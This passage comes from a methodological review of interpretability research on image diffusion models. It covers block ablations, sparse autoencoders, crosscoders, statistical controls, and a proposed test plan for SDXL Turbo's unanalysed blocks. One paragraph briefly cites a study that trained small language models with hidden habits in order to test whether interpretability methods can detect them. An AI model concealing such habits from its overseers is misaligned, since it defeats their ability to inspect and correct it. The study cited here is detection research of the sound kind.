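Nobody has measured $p_L$, so it could be anything from 0 to 1. If every block counts equally, $f$ is 4/11 and $p$ lies between 29% and 93%. The gap between these bounds is $1-f$, or 64 percentage points, whatever the value of $p_A$, so more work on the same four blocks can't narrow it.

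Counting transformer layers instead of blocks gives $f = 40/70$ and a range of 46% to 89%. Analysing down.2.0 and up.0.2 as well, and again finding 80%, would narrow this range to between 69% and 83%. Those two blocks would be the most useful to test next, although counting by blocks would still give a range of 44% to 89% after testing them.

Reporting 80% for the whole network would assume that the left-out blocks resemble the four analysed ones, which Surkov and colleagues picked because they seemed to have the highest impact on the picture. Turning up a feature in such a block is more likely to change the picture visibly, so the block is more likely to pass a test of causal effects. If the left-out blocks had a share of only 30%, another invented number, the network's share would be 48%. The bias could also go the other way, since a block with little overall impact may still contain features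 that are easy to name. The size of the error can't be worked out from how the blocks were selected.

### Sampling the left-out blocks

A random sample avoids this bias, but a small one can easily miss the exceptions. If $m$ of $N$ left-out blocks would fail a test, and a researcher tests $n$ of them at random, the probability of finding no failure is

$$\binom{N-m}{n}\Big/\binom{N}{n}$$

For three tests among SDXL Turbo's seven left-out blocks, this gives:

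| Blocks that would fail | Chance that all three tests pass |
|---|---|
| 1 | 57% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 3 | 11% |
| 4 | 3% |
| 5 or more | 0% |

So three passes are good evidence against four or more failures, but poor evidence that every block would pass. Even six tests would miss a single bad block one time in seven. With so few blocks, it makes more sense to test them all.

Sampling is more useful in FLUX, where 47 of the 57 blocks are outside the list of ten "vital" layers. If five of the 47 would fail, three random tests would miss all five 71% of the time, and it would take 21 tests to bring that risk below 5%. The sample should also include both of FLUX's block types, because results from one type are weak evidence about the other. In Fan and colleagues' numbering, blocks 0 to 18 process text and image in separate streams, and blocks 19 to 56 process them in a single stream.

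A single block that is much less interpretable than the others refutes the claim that every block is interpretable to a similar degree. But a block can also fail a test because the autoencoder trained badly or because an automatic captioner failed to describe clear features. Researchers should therefore repeat a failed test with a second dictionary or with human judges before concluding that the block is less interpretable.

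### Interventions on every block

Several groups have intervened on every block of a diffusion transformer, one at a time. *Stable Flow* did this by bypassing each block of FLUX. *Calibri* (2026) repeated the test with 64 prompts written by a language model and scored the images with ImageReward, a model that predicts which images people prefer. In both tests, the blocks contributed unevenly.

*Calibri* then multiplied each block's output by six factors from 0 to 1.5. For every block, at least one factor gave a better preference score than the original setting. This suggests that every block of FLUX affects quality, but with six tries per block, a few of these improvements could be luck, so the best factors need checking on new prompts. The score also can't show what each block contributes.

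*TexTailor* (2026) covered FLUX.1-dev, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Qwen-Image. In FLUX, removing the 18th block caused an unusually large drop. This is block 18 if the count starts at zero and block 17 if it starts at one, and both are among *Stable Flow*'s vital layers. *TexTailor* suggests that the drop may come from the boundary between the two block types. If so, it would be risky to treat this block as typical of either type.

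The results for single-stream blocks depend on what the researchers remove. *HierarchicalPrune* (2025) removed parts of blocks in FLUX.1-schnell, alone and in combination, and found early double-stream blocks sensitive and single-stream blocks remarkably resilient. Yet *Stable Flow*, which bypassed whole blocks, counts five single-stream blocks of FLUX.1-dev as vital. Removing part of a block is a milder intervention than bypassing all of it, and the two studies also used different versions of FLUX.

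Blocks also differ in the kind of change they produce. *Breaking the Lock-in* (2026) weakened the constant ("DC") component of the signal block by block in FLUX.1-dev. The effects varied by block and were most visible in texture and colour. These sweeps give good reason to expect differences between blocks, but they don't show how many blocks have effects that a person could describe.

### Dictionaries at several depths

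To find that out, a study would have to look at the features inside each block. A brief literature search found no study that had trained sparse autoencoders on every block of a diffusion model, but the search was too limited to rule one out. The closest studies sampled several depths.

In *Revelio* (2025), Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram trained autoencoders on the bottleneck (the middle) of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and on three levels of its upsampling path. They gave the network an empty prompt and real photographs with a little added noise. For each feature, they took the ten photographs that activated it most and measured the standard deviation of their class labels. A lower value should mean that the feature responds to fewer classes.

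| Part of the U-Net | Oxford-IIIT Pet | Caltech-101 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| bottleneck | 9.48 | 9.35 | 25.35 |
| upsampling level 0 | 9.90 | 15.65 | 29.10 |
| upsampling level 1 | 8.59 | 21.33 | 34.3 |
| upsampling level 2 | 9.67 | 25.61 | 36.38 |

Upsampling level 1 was best at separating breeds of cats and dogs, and the bottleneck came second. The bottleneck was best on the two datasets with more varied objects, which a study using only pets would have missed.

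The measure itself is questionable because it seems to treat class labels as ordinary numbers. A feature for breeds 1 and 2 would then score better than an equally specific feature for breeds 1 and 37. If the 37 breeds were numbered in order, ten random photographs would score about 10. All four results for pets are only slightly better than that. The bottleneck's 9.35 on Caltech-101, however, is far below the roughly 28 expected by chance if its hundred-odd categories were equally common.

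Kim and colleagues' classifiers give clearer evidence of a difference. A small classifier trained on the same activations identified the correct breed in 70.0% of photographs using the bottleneck and in 88.6% using upsampling level 1. The team also trained autoencoders on blocks 6, 10, 14, 18 and 22 of a diffusion transformer. Label scores there were lowest at block 14 (9.05), but only slightly below those at block 6 (10.18) and block 22 (9.84).

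*Revelio* left out the downsampling path because its information reaches the upsampling path through skip connections, which link the two directly. This is a reason to expect the same information in both paths, but not equally interpretable features. In SDXL Turbo, the block that seems to set the composition is on the downsampling path. *Revelio* also did not change any features during generation, so it measures only what someone can read from the activations.

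Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made a more systematic comparison in *D-Scope*. They trained 150 autoencoders on blocks 2, 8, 14, 20 and 26 (which they call layers) of two image generators, SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt. At each block, they tried three kinds of autoencoder and five ways of preparing the data. If blocks are counted from zero, each network must have at least 27, so the study covers less than a fifth of either.

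An autoencoder for layer 2 of Nitro explained 99.97% of the variance, but only about 280 of its 18,432 features (1.5%) had been active recently in training. The team then sampled 184 features and found that only one (0.5%) was active in at least 64 different images. Comparing blocks by variance explained alone would have put this autoencoder near the top, although it contained hardly anything to interpret.

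In matched comparisons, layer 26 explained less variance than layer 2 but had equal or better coverage on the 64-image test. Results for the layers in between didn't always rise or fall steadily, so a researcher can't safely estimate results for the untested blocks by drawing a line through the five tested ones. Each set-up also had only one training run, so it's unclear how much of the variation would recur with a different random start.

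The steering results cover less of the network because Xu and colleagues tested edits mostly with dictionaries from the middle layer. The study therefore gives almost no evidence on how control changes with depth. *TIDE* (2025), an earlier study of PixArt-XL, also trained a separate autoencoder for each layer it studied, but it covered only specific layers.

Mazur and colleagues came closer to continuous coverage by modelling the feed-forward parts of blocks 0 to 15 of the 57 blocks in FLUX.1-schnell. They left out the 38 single-stream blocks because of the compute required. Neighbouring blocks still differed a lot. When the team traced the sources of image features in block 12, most connections from the image stream at the last denoising step came from blocks 0, 1 and 4 to 7, while blocks 2 and 3 were nearly inactive at every step. Sampling only blocks 2 and 3 would therefore have given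 a very different impression from sampling only 4 and 5.

Language-model studies face the same problem. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, trained small language models to have hidden habits, then measured how easily four interpretability methods could find them. For each method, they reported the best result from two or three layers. This is reasonable for testing whether a method can find the habit at all, but the score describes the best layer tested rather than a typical one. If three layers had the same true score and independent errors with a hypothetical standard deviation of 0.10, the best score would be 0.08 too high on average. The results also varied with the training method, the habit and the model's architecture, which is another reason not to assume that one good layer represents a network.

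### Acting only on the left-out blocks

Most localisation studies intervene on the layers they have selected. The reverse test intervenes on all the other layers instead. With prompt swaps, for example, the other layers receive "a house" while the selected layers still receive "a house in the style of Van Gogh".

The test is most useful together with the original one. The table shows how to interpret the two results. "Large" means close to the change caused by withholding the content everywhere.

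| Withheld from the analysed set only | Withheld from the left-out blocks only | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| large change | small change | the analysed set is necessary and nearly sufficient |
| large change | large change | both groups are necessary |
| small change | small change | either group can supply the content alone |
| small change | large change | the study analysed the wrong blocks |

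In their experiment on written words, Staniszewski and colleagues gave the new word to three of SDXL's 70 layers and achieved 0.13 of the 0.15 points available. The only missing test is giving the new word to the other 67 layers instead. If that achieved about 0.02, the three layers would account for nearly all of the effect. If it also achieved 0.13, the network could evidently get the word through either set of layers.

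Those three layers are also the best evidence that one of the blocks left out of the SDXL Turbo study has an interpretable role. Layers 55 to 57 fall within up.0.2 if the cross-attention layers are counted in the order SDXL runs them, whether the count starts at zero or one. The size of their weight matrices is consistent with this, since the layers in the next three blocks are only half as wide. So up.0.2 seems to be where information about a word's spelling enters SDXL. The experiment used SDXL and not SDXL Turbo, but the two share an architecture, and distillation is unlikely to have moved this role to another block. The four analysed blocks therefore probably don't account for everything in the picture when the prompt asks for written text, such as a road sign.

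An ablation version of the reverse test switches off all seven left-out blocks and keeps the four running. Setting a block's update to zero can itself damage the picture, so it is safer to replace each update with its average over many prompts, which removes the prompt-specific part and keeps the part common to all prompts. If the picture still matches the prompt, the four blocks are sufficient for whatever the score measures. If it doesn't match even with averages, at least one left-out block was supplying something the four couldn't replace.

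### Removing blocks together

To find blocks that back each other up, which a one-at-a-time screen can miss, a researcher has to remove them together. Let $\Delta(a)$ be the change in the picture after removing block $a$, and $\Delta(a,b)$ the change after removing $a$ and $b$ together. Their interaction is

$$I(a,b) = \Delta(a,b) - \Delta(a) - \Delta(b)$$

The numbers in this table are illustrations.

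| How the blocks work | $\Delta(a)$ | $\Delta(b)$ | $\Delta(a,b)$ | $I(a,b)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate small jobs | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Each can do the other's job | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Both are necessary for one job | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | −0.60 |

A screen with a cut-off of 0.10 would reject both blocks in the second row, although together they matter as much as the blocks in the third row.

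The formula assumes that changes add up on the chosen scale, which is not guaranteed with LPIPS. Text-recognition software may read a word with one damaged letter but not with two, which would produce a positive interaction between unrelated blocks. It is worth computing the interaction for many pairs to see what is normal, and using more than one score.

Testing every pair of blocks is easy in SDXL Turbo, which has 55 pairs, but harder in FLUX, which has 1,596. Testing pairs also misses redundancy among larger groups. If any one of three blocks can do a job alone, removing two of them changes nothing. Removing whole groups first, then splitting those that matter, usually takes less computation.

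Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Safe In-context Image Generation in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers*, removed blocks from FLUX.1. When they removed any one of double-stream blocks 2 to 19, counting from one, the pictures still showed the requested content, such as the words "hello world". When they removed all 18, the pictures were plausible but no longer matched the prompt. The single-stream blocks behaved similarly, apart from the last one, which affected colour and fine texture. The first double-stream block was also an exception, because adding mild noise to its text processing was enough to lose the prompt, and later blocks couldn't recover it.

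Yang and colleagues conclude that the middle blocks are redundant and interchangeable. Redundancy is plausible, but their evidence is a set of example pictures, and small separate contributions could look the same. If each of the 18 blocks contributed 0.03 to the match with the prompt (an illustration again), nobody would notice the loss of one. Removing all of them would cost 0.54 without any block ever having stood in for another. To tell these explanations apart, one needs the sum of the individual effects as well as the joint effect:

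$$I(S) = \Delta(S) - \sum_{i \in S}\Delta(i)$$

Calling the blocks "interchangeable" is also hard to reconcile with *Stable Flow*, where bypassing some of them changed the picture's subject or layout. The blocks may be interchangeable for keeping a picture faithful to its prompt, but not for producing a particular picture.

Mazur and colleagues found a strong interaction between features in FLUX.1-schnell. They identified a feature that is active on the word "dog" and appears to suppress cats. Reversing it alone never turned a dog into a cat in 36 pictures, and suppressing the dog features alone did so once. Doing both did so in 13 of 36 (36.1%), an interaction of about 33 percentage points. The team acknowledges that intervention strengths differed across the three conditions, but both interventions were weaker when combined, so extra strength is unlikely to explain the result. Anyone screening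 features one at a time would have discarded the suppressor.

A network may already have a backup for a component before it is removed, or the backup may appear only in response to the removal. Language-model researchers call the second case self-repair, in which a later layer changes its output after an ablation and partly compensates for what was lost. Yang and colleagues suggest something like this when they write that subsequent blocks can compensate for a disturbed one, but their pictures don't show whether the later blocks changed their behaviour.

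To test whether a later block $b$ compensates for the removal of block $a$, one can run the network twice with $a$ removed, the second time forcing $b$ to make the same update as in the normal run. If the picture is worse the second time, $b$ had been adjusting to repair the damage. If it stays the same, any backup from $b$ was already part of its normal update. This test is simplest in SDXL Turbo's one-step setting, because with several steps $b$ would also receive a different half-finished picture.

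### Controls for size and strength

Any large enough intervention will change a picture, so an effect in the analysed blocks means little unless it is compared with an equally large intervention elsewhere. The standard control is to intervene on many random sets of equal size, which shows the normal range of effects. In SDXL Turbo, however, matching the number of blocks doesn't match their size, because the four analysed blocks contain 40 transformer layers and the seven left-out blocks contain only 30. It is better to compare the seven with each group of three analysed blocks, which also has 30 layers. Similarly, one can compare down.2.0 and up.0.2 as a pair with each of the six pairs of analysed blocks.

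A matched control substantially changes the interpretation of Mazur and colleagues' results on colour. FLUX tends to draw stop signs red even when the prompt asks for white. Suppressing one red feature gave the requested colour in 56.2% of pictures, and adding three more features from the team's circuit raised this by 26 percentage points, to 82.1%. When the three added features were instead ones often active together with the red one, the figure was 76.7%, and the difference between the two sets was not statistically significant. The circuit had a clearer advantage in preserving the object, which it destroyed in 13.8% of pictures compared with 21.7%. The team did not test three extra features chosen at random, which would have shown how much of the gain comes from simply changing four features instead of one.

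The strength of an intervention needs matching as well. Internal vectors can be much longer in one block than in another, so the same push may be tiny in one and overwhelming in the other. Xu and colleagues handle this by adding a feature's direction as

$$h' = h + \rho\,R(t)\,\hat{u}$$

at the selected locations. Here $\hat{u}$ is the direction with its length set to 1, $R(t)$ is the typical length of the block's internal vectors at step $t$ in unmodified runs, and $\rho$ is the relative strength. With $\rho = 0.1$, a block with vectors of length 50 gets a push of 5, and one with vectors of length 200 gets a push of 20. (Both lengths are illustrations.)

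Scaling the push by vector length makes blocks easier to compare, but not perfectly. If most of a vector's length comes from a component that is the same for every picture, scaling by the full length makes the push too strong. Subtracting the average vector before measuring the length would help, and a study could report results under both scalings.

Another necessary control is a random direction of the same length, which the main steering benchmark in *D-Scope* lacks. For each edit, the team tried several strengths and kept the one with the best score, so even a meaningless direction could show some improvement. The retrieved features produced large average gains, between 69% and 82% of those from a reference that had access to the target picture, so chance is unlikely to explain all of the improvement. But comparing blocks requires an estimate of how much of it is due to chance. Wu and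 Summa's study of attention sinks used random masking as a comparable control.

### One dictionary for several blocks

Separate autoencoders make it hard to tell whether a feature in a left-out block is new. Down.2.0 might have a feature for umbrellas that looks like one in down.2.1, but each autoencoder has its own dictionary, and nothing links the two entries. A *crosscoder* learns one set of features for several layers at once. As *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) explains, it is a generalised sparse autoencoder whose shared features must reconstruct the activations of every included layer:

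$$z = \sigma\Big(\sum_\ell W_{enc}^\ell a^\ell + b\Big), \qquad \hat{a}^\ell = W_{dec}^\ell z + b^\ell$$

Here $a^\ell$ is the activation in layer $\ell$, and each entry of $z$ is the strength of one shared feature. Each feature has its own direction in each layer, and the length of that direction shows how much the feature contributes there. A feature with a long direction in down.2.1 and a near-zero one in the left-out blocks would be specific to the analysed set. Barez and colleagues also describe a causal version that computes features only from the current and earlier layers, to match the order in which the network runs.

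Training the crosscoder on each block's update, which contains only what that block adds, would be better for this purpose than training it on the residual stream. The stream carries earlier additions forward, so a feature for umbrellas written by one block can appear in all later layers even if those layers don't use it.

Crosscoders may also make the left-out blocks look more like the analysed ones than they are. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) points out that when a crosscoder compares two language models, its training favours features that the models share over features that only one of them has. The same could happen with blocks, since a shared feature reduces the error in several places at once. Adding a few artificial features to one block's activations would show whether the crosscoder identifies them as exclusive to that block.

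A crosscoder also covers only the layers it is trained on. *fmxcoders* (2026) trained crosscoders on four language models with between 12 and 26 layers, and each crosscoder covered eight middle layers. A single search found no crosscoder trained on an image diffusion model. A crosscoder for SDXL Turbo would have to match the 16 by 16 grid of the large blocks to the 32 by 32 grid of the small ones, for instance by combining four small-block locations into one.

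### A test plan for SDXL Turbo's seven left-out blocks

Only seven blocks of SDXL Turbo were left out, which makes it a good model for replacing bounds with measurements. These blocks come in two sizes, and the details below are for images of 512 by 512 pixels.

| Left-out blocks | Transformer layers in each | Grid | Numbers per vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| down.2.0, up.0.2 | 10 | 16 × 16 | 1,280 |
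| down.1.0, down.1.1, up.1.0, up.1.1, up.1.2 | 2 | 32 × 32 | 640 |

The sample sizes and pass marks in this plan are suggestions. Researchers should fix their own before they see any results.

1. *Repeat the screen with scores.* Ablate each of the 11 blocks on 256 new prompts, once with zeros and once with the block's average update. This takes 5,632 ablated pictures. Report LPIPS, CLIP score and a standard error for every block, and include prompts with several objects and with written words.
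2. *Remove blocks together.* Using average updates, remove every pair of blocks, all seven left-out blocks at once, and each group of three analysed blocks. These 60 conditions need 15,360 pictures. They provide the interactions and the comparisons between groups of equal size.
3. *Train the missing dictionaries.* Use the same captions and sparsity as for the original four, with 5,120 features for each large block and 2,560 for each small one. The finer grid produces four times as many vectors, so sample a quarter of them. Train each dictionary twice from different random starts, and report how many features are ever active as well as the variance explained. If few are active, retrain before blaming the block. Starting from the average activation, as Xu and colleagues did, increased the share of active features in all their matched comparisons.
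4. *Test features without captions.* Take 100 random features from each of the 11 blocks, and ask people which of two edited pictures has the given feature changed, as suggested earlier for the original four. Use pushes of the same relative strength in every block. A block passes if people are right for at least 63 of its 100 features. Guessing would achieve this in only 0.6% of blocks.
5. *Run the reverse test on edits.* Repeat RIEBench, the image-editing benchmark used for the original four, with features from those four only, from the seven only, and from all 11. With 296 examples, this makes 888 pictures for each combination of feature count and strength. Rank the features by their effects on separate pictures. Add edits that change a written word, where up.0.2 should do well.

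A pass in the fourth step shows that a block has recognisable effects, but not that it has them to the same degree as another block. If people are right about roughly three quarters of the features in each block, testing 100 features per block leaves an uncertainty of about 12 percentage points in the difference between the two success rates. Reducing this to 6 points would take 400 features per block.

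| Result | What it supports |
|---|---|
| All seven pass, with success rates close to those of the original four | The uniformity claim, for the tested prompts and number of steps |
| Only the two large blocks pass | A claim about the large blocks, which hold 60 of the 70 layers |
| All seven fail with well-trained dictionaries | The original findings for the four blocks, but not the uniformity claim |
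| Edits work with the original four but not with the seven, and removing the seven leaves the edited content intact | Completeness for those edits only |
| Edits work with either group | Redundancy, so removing the content would probably require changes in both groups |

If there is time for only part of the plan, down.2.0 and up.0.2 should be tested first. They are the same size as the analysed blocks, so a difference in the results would be hard to attribute to size, and their dictionaries can be trained with the original set-up.

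## Testing other denoising steps, prompts and models

Even if all 11 blocks of SDXL Turbo passed those tests, the result would apply only to one network, a few denoising steps and one set of prompts. A block receives almost pure noise at the start of a long run and an almost finished picture at the end, so it may do different work at different steps. An effect can also depend on different layers when the prompt names a different artist, the model changes, or someone trains the same model again from a new random start.

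### Reusing a dictionary at other steps

Surkov and colleagues trained their autoencoders on pictures that SDXL Turbo made in a single step. They then applied them, without further training, to 100 images from each of two other settings: SDXL Turbo with four steps, and the base SDXL model with 20. At each step they measured the explained variance, which is usually defined as

$$EV = 1 - \frac{\sum \|h - h'\|^2}{\sum \|h - \bar h\|^2}$$

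where $h$ is a block's update at one location, $h'$ is the autoencoder's reconstruction and $\bar h$ is the average update. They write that the explained variance "remains high" throughout, but they plot the values and don't state them. The test on base SDXL was harder than the number of steps suggests. The team's vector counts imply a grid of 32 by 32 locations per image there, compared with 16 by 16 in SDXL Turbo, so the size of the picture changed as well.

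However, the test used the most accurate dictionaries, which have 160 active features per location, and with that many features even a meaningless dictionary can do fairly well. Suppose the updates were Gaussian noise with 1,280 entries, and the features were the individual entries, each with a positive and a negative version. Keeping the 160 largest entries would explain about half of the variance, while keeping the ten largest would explain only about 7%. This baseline is rough because real updates are not pure noise, but it suggests that a curve for the ten-feature dictionaries, which are also the source of the named features, would have been more informative.

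The team also checked whether the same features stay active during a run by computing the cosine similarity between feature strengths at consecutive steps. The active features settled quickly and then overlapped strongly for most of the run. But comparing only neighbouring steps could miss a slow drift. If the similarity were 0.95, for example, the angle between neighbouring steps would be about 18 degrees. Five such turns in the same direction make 90 degrees, at which point the two sets of active features have nothing in common. A 20-step run could therefore replace all its features while every neighbouring pair of steps looked nearly identical. Comparing every step with the first and the last would show whether this happened. It would also help to compare different pictures at the same step, because features that are active in almost every picture raise the overlap without showing anything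 about this one.

### Repeating the intervention at each step

A dictionary may reconstruct a block's updates well even if its features no longer respond to the same things or later blocks no longer use them. In SDXL Turbo, the autoencoder for down.2.1 explained more variance than the other three, yet its errors changed the picture the most. Similarly, a feature for tiger stripes could help reconstruct the update at step 18 of 20 but have no visible effect there, because the picture is nearly finished. To find out, one has to add the feature at that step and look at the result.

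Surkov and colleagues tested different denoising steps in 25-step runs of base SDXL with seven features, including ones for tiger texture, cartoons and beards. They added each feature from step 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20 until the end, and then only within single five-step windows. Adding a feature throughout the run changed the picture a lot, and starting later preserved more of the original. In the single-window tests, features of up.0.1 started to work later in the run than features of down.2.1.

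This is plausible if down.2.1 mainly sets the composition and up.0.1 mainly adds colour and texture. The team cites earlier work on multi-step models, which found that layout forms first, then content, then material and style. In one-step SDXL Turbo, a similar order seems to appear across the network's depth.

The evidence for the difference in timing is a set of example pictures, though, many of a pirate or a cat. The interventions also differed in area as well as block. The team added the cartoon feature to the whole picture but the tiger texture only to the pirate's face and most of the cat, which may affect when a change becomes visible.

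A fairer comparison would add features from each block over the same area and at the same relative strength. It would also have to allow for the advantage of early windows, since every later step builds on a picture that has already changed. If $E_{b,w}$ is the average effect of adding features of block $b$ in window $w$, one can compare each window's share of the block's total:

$$s_{b,w} = \frac{E_{b,w}}{\sum_{w'} E_{b,w'}}$$

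If the later windows account for a larger share of the effect in up.0.1 than in down.2.1, the claim about timing holds. With 100 random features from each of the four blocks, five windows and ten prompts, this takes 20,000 edited pictures. The measure of effect should include whether the intended content appears, because a late push may damage the picture without adding any tiger stripes. Reporting results by step would be useful for other methods too, since Li and Ye found that most of the gain in image editing comes from early steps.

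An intervention can also fail in another model for a technical reason. Base SDXL uses classifier-free guidance, which SDXL Turbo doesn't use by default, and a feature added to both the prompted and the unprompted run largely cancels out. Anyone who copied the SDXL Turbo procedure exactly could have concluded that the tiger feature doesn't transfer to SDXL, when the intervention was just too weak. For the same reason, a strength of 5 in one model isn't comparable to 5 in the other.

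The team also reused features from one-step FLUX.1-schnell in four-step FLUX.1-schnell and 25-step FLUX.1-dev. The example pictures changed as intended, which suggests that a direction learned in one version of FLUX keeps its meaning in the other. The result is little evidence about layer 18 of FLUX.1-dev, because the team added each feature to the output of every layer from 18 onwards. A test of that layer would apply the original autoencoder to its updates in FLUX.1-dev, check that the feature is active on the right pictures, and then remove the feature at that layer alone.

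### Artists, celebrities and animals

The number of blocks that supply a style can differ a lot between artists in the same model. Zarei and colleagues ranked PixArt-α's 28 blocks separately for each artist and withheld the artist's name from the top $K$ blocks. They counted a style as still present if its style-similarity score stayed above a fixed threshold.

| Artists | Blocks needed to remove the style | Share of the 28 blocks |
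|---|---|---|
| about 80% of those tested | up to 4 | up to 14% |
| Picasso | 6–8 | 21–29% |
| Van Gogh | about 12 | about 43% |

Van Gogh is the usual example in this field, but in PixArt-α he is far from typical. Testing only Van Gogh would suggest that style depends on nearly half of the network, but Patrick Caulfield's style needed fewer blocks. The choice of two layers for style in Stable Diffusion 1.5 rests on a published curve for Van Gogh alone, and it isn't known whether he is typical there. Averages can also hide differences between artists. In the earlier comparison of six-block sets in PixArt-α, the average drop in style combines artists whose style disappeared with artists whose style stayed largely intact.

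Testing more seeds or scenes for the same artist can't reveal this kind of variation, so a study has to sample different artists. If a fifth of artists need more than four blocks, a random sample of five will miss all of them 33% of the time. The sample needs at least 14 artists to bring that risk below 5%.

Some of the difference between artists may come from the threshold. As a hypothetical example, suppose the threshold is 0.6 and each withheld block lowers the score by 0.05. A style that starts at 0.7 will fall below the threshold after three blocks, while one that starts at 0.9 will take seven, even though each block has the same effect on both. If PixArt-α reproduces Van Gogh's style unusually well, that style would seem to need more blocks for this reason alone.

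Results also vary with the kind of content. Zarei and colleagues built a dataset of six categories: artistic styles, celebrities, copyrighted characters, landmarks, animals and sensitive content such as nudity. After each prompt swap, they asked LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures, whether the content was still there. In FLUX, withholding the content from the top-ranked blocks lowered the LLaVA score much more for celebrities, places and copyrighted characters than for animals. The team concludes that FLUX spreads information about animals over more blocks than information about those other categories.

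That may be right, but animals could also score higher by luck. A model that receives "an animal" in place of "a black panther" will sometimes draw a panther anyway, especially if the rest of the prompt mentions a jungle. A model that receives "a person" in place of "Albert Einstein" will hardly ever draw Einstein. A comparison between categories therefore needs the score $s_{\text{all}}$ that remains when every block gets the neutral prompt:

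$$\text{share removed} = \frac{s_0 - s_K}{s_0 - s_{\text{all}}}$$

Here $s_0$ is the normal score and $s_K$ is the score after withholding the content from $K$ blocks. The next table uses invented numbers.

| Content | $s_0$ | $s_K$ | $s_{\text{all}}$ | Drop | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity | 95% | 25% | 5% | 70 points | 78% |
| Animal | 95% | 60% | 40% | 35 points | 64% |

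The drop for the celebrity is twice as large, but correcting for lucky guesses removes most of the difference. The actual numbers could equally support the original conclusion.

The same study also found that one diffusion transformer, SANA, concentrated information in a narrow set of blocks, while another, PixArt-α, spread it more widely, though some blocks still stood out. The supporting heatmaps show how often each block ranked in the top 40% for different content. A random ranking would put every block there 40% of the time, so only clear departures from 40% are evidence of concentration.

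### The same searches in other models

LocoGen, the method that gives a few neighbouring cross-attention layers a different prompt, has been tested on five models. The table shows the first layer of the best window that Basu and colleagues report for each kind of content, with the number of layers in brackets where they give it.

| Model | Style | Objects | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 8 (2) | 6 (2) | 6 (2) |
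| OpenJourney | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 8 (2 or 3) | 8 (3) | 7 (3) |
| SDXL | 45 (3) | 15 (5) | 45 (3 or 5) |
| DeepFloyd | depends on the prompt | depends on the prompt | depends on the prompt |

(Where the table gives two window sizes, the paper's text and a figure caption disagree.)

In four of the five models, a small window had a visible effect on each kind of content, but the window's relative position was less consistent across models. Assuming Stable Diffusion 1.5's layers are numbered 1 to 16, its style window starts halfway through the network. That would correspond to layer 35 of SDXL's 70, but SDXL's best style window starts at layer 45. For objects, the same scaling predicts about layer 26, but the best window is at layer 15. Finding the best windows in a new model will therefore require repeating the search.

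OpenJourney is a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned on images from Midjourney, another image generator, and it has the same locations. Basu and colleagues take this as a sign that the locations depend more on the architecture than on the training data. But OpenJourney started from Stable Diffusion 1.5's weights, and light fine-tuning may not have moved them. Stable Diffusion 2.1 is a better test because it has a similar U-Net with separately trained weights. Its style window starts at the same layer, but its object window starts two layers later and its fact window one layer later. Basu and colleagues suggest that its different text encoder may be responsible.

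DeepFloyd is the clearest exception. Its best window started at layer 6 for "The British Monarch" and at layer 12 for "The President of the United States", even though both prompts depend on a fact about who holds an office. DeepFloyd may process the two in different places, or no window may have much influence, in which case the best one would depend mostly on chance. Splitting the seeds for each prompt into two halves and searching each half separately could distinguish these explanations. If the best window starts at layer 6 in both halves for the monarch and at layer 12 in both for the president, the difference is real. If the best starting layer changes between halves of the same prompt, there is no stable location to report.

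Results from causal tracing, which restores one layer in a run with a corrupted caption, varied even more. In the U-Nets of the Stable Diffusion models, many layers could restore the content. In SDXL only about 5% of layers could, and in DeepFloyd no layer had a strong effect. Under causal tracing, a single component in the text encoder of early Stable Diffusion models had also restored every kind of content. Basu and colleagues found it again in Stable Diffusion 2.1, but not in SDXL or DeepFloyd. They propose that it appears only when a model uses one CLIP text encoder by itself. SDXL combines two such encoders, and DeepFloyd uses T5, a different kind of encoder.

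With so few models tested, other explanations are possible. In SDXL, restoring a component in one encoder leaves the other encoder's output corrupted. If both outputs must be intact to produce the right picture, no single restoration can succeed, even if each encoder has a component like the one in Stable Diffusion 1.5. Restoring the matching component in both encoders at once would test this. If that brought the content back, the failure would have come from restoring one component at a time, and the original finding would extend to SDXL with a small change.

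### Training the same network again

A finding can also depend on the random numbers that set a network's initial weights. Few groups could afford to train SDXL five times, so evidence for this has to come from small models. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Diffusion Models*, Roy (2025) trained a 262-million-parameter network from five random seeds and analysed it. The network generates faces of 64 by 64 pixels without a text prompt. The data were 2,000 computer-generated faces and 2,000 photographs from CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits.

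One of the main claims was that photographs require more complex processing than synthetic faces. A layer's complexity score is the standard deviation of its activations multiplied by their range and sparsity. In the main analysis, the average score was 0.116 for photographs and 0.114 for synthetic faces (p < 0.001). Across the five trained networks, however, the ratio between the two was 1.01 ± 0.11 and ranged from 0.82 to 1.15. Synthetic faces scored higher in some networks, and Roy acknowledges that the difference is not robust.

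The two results are compatible because they measure different kinds of uncertainty. If a study trains $M$ networks and tests each on $N$ images, the standard error of the average is given by

$$SE^2 = \frac{\sigma_{\text{network}}^2}{M} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{image}}^2}{MN}$$

where the two $\sigma$ values describe how much results vary between networks and between images. With one network, testing more images shrinks only the second term. A tiny p-value then shows that this particular network treats the two kinds of faces differently, and says nothing about the next network. With a variation of 0.11 between networks, it would take roughly 300 trained networks to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference as small as 2%. (Roy also gives an effect size of 0.80 for this difference, but the printed averages and standard deviations imply about 0.27.)

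The study's most striking ablation result didn't go through the same check. Removing the middle layers produced what Roy calls a "153.8% performance degradation", defined as

$$I = \frac{MSE_{\text{ablated}} - MSE_{\text{baseline}}}{MSE_{\text{baseline}}}$$

The mean squared error rose from 0.0246 to 0.0624, about two and a half times its original value, though the abstract gives a different maximum, 128.3%. This was measured on synthetic faces at one noise level, $t=300$ out of 1,000, and the error at a single step doesn't show how a finished picture would look. Roy reports no ablation results for the separate seeds, so it's unclear whether the middle layers would rank first in another trained network.

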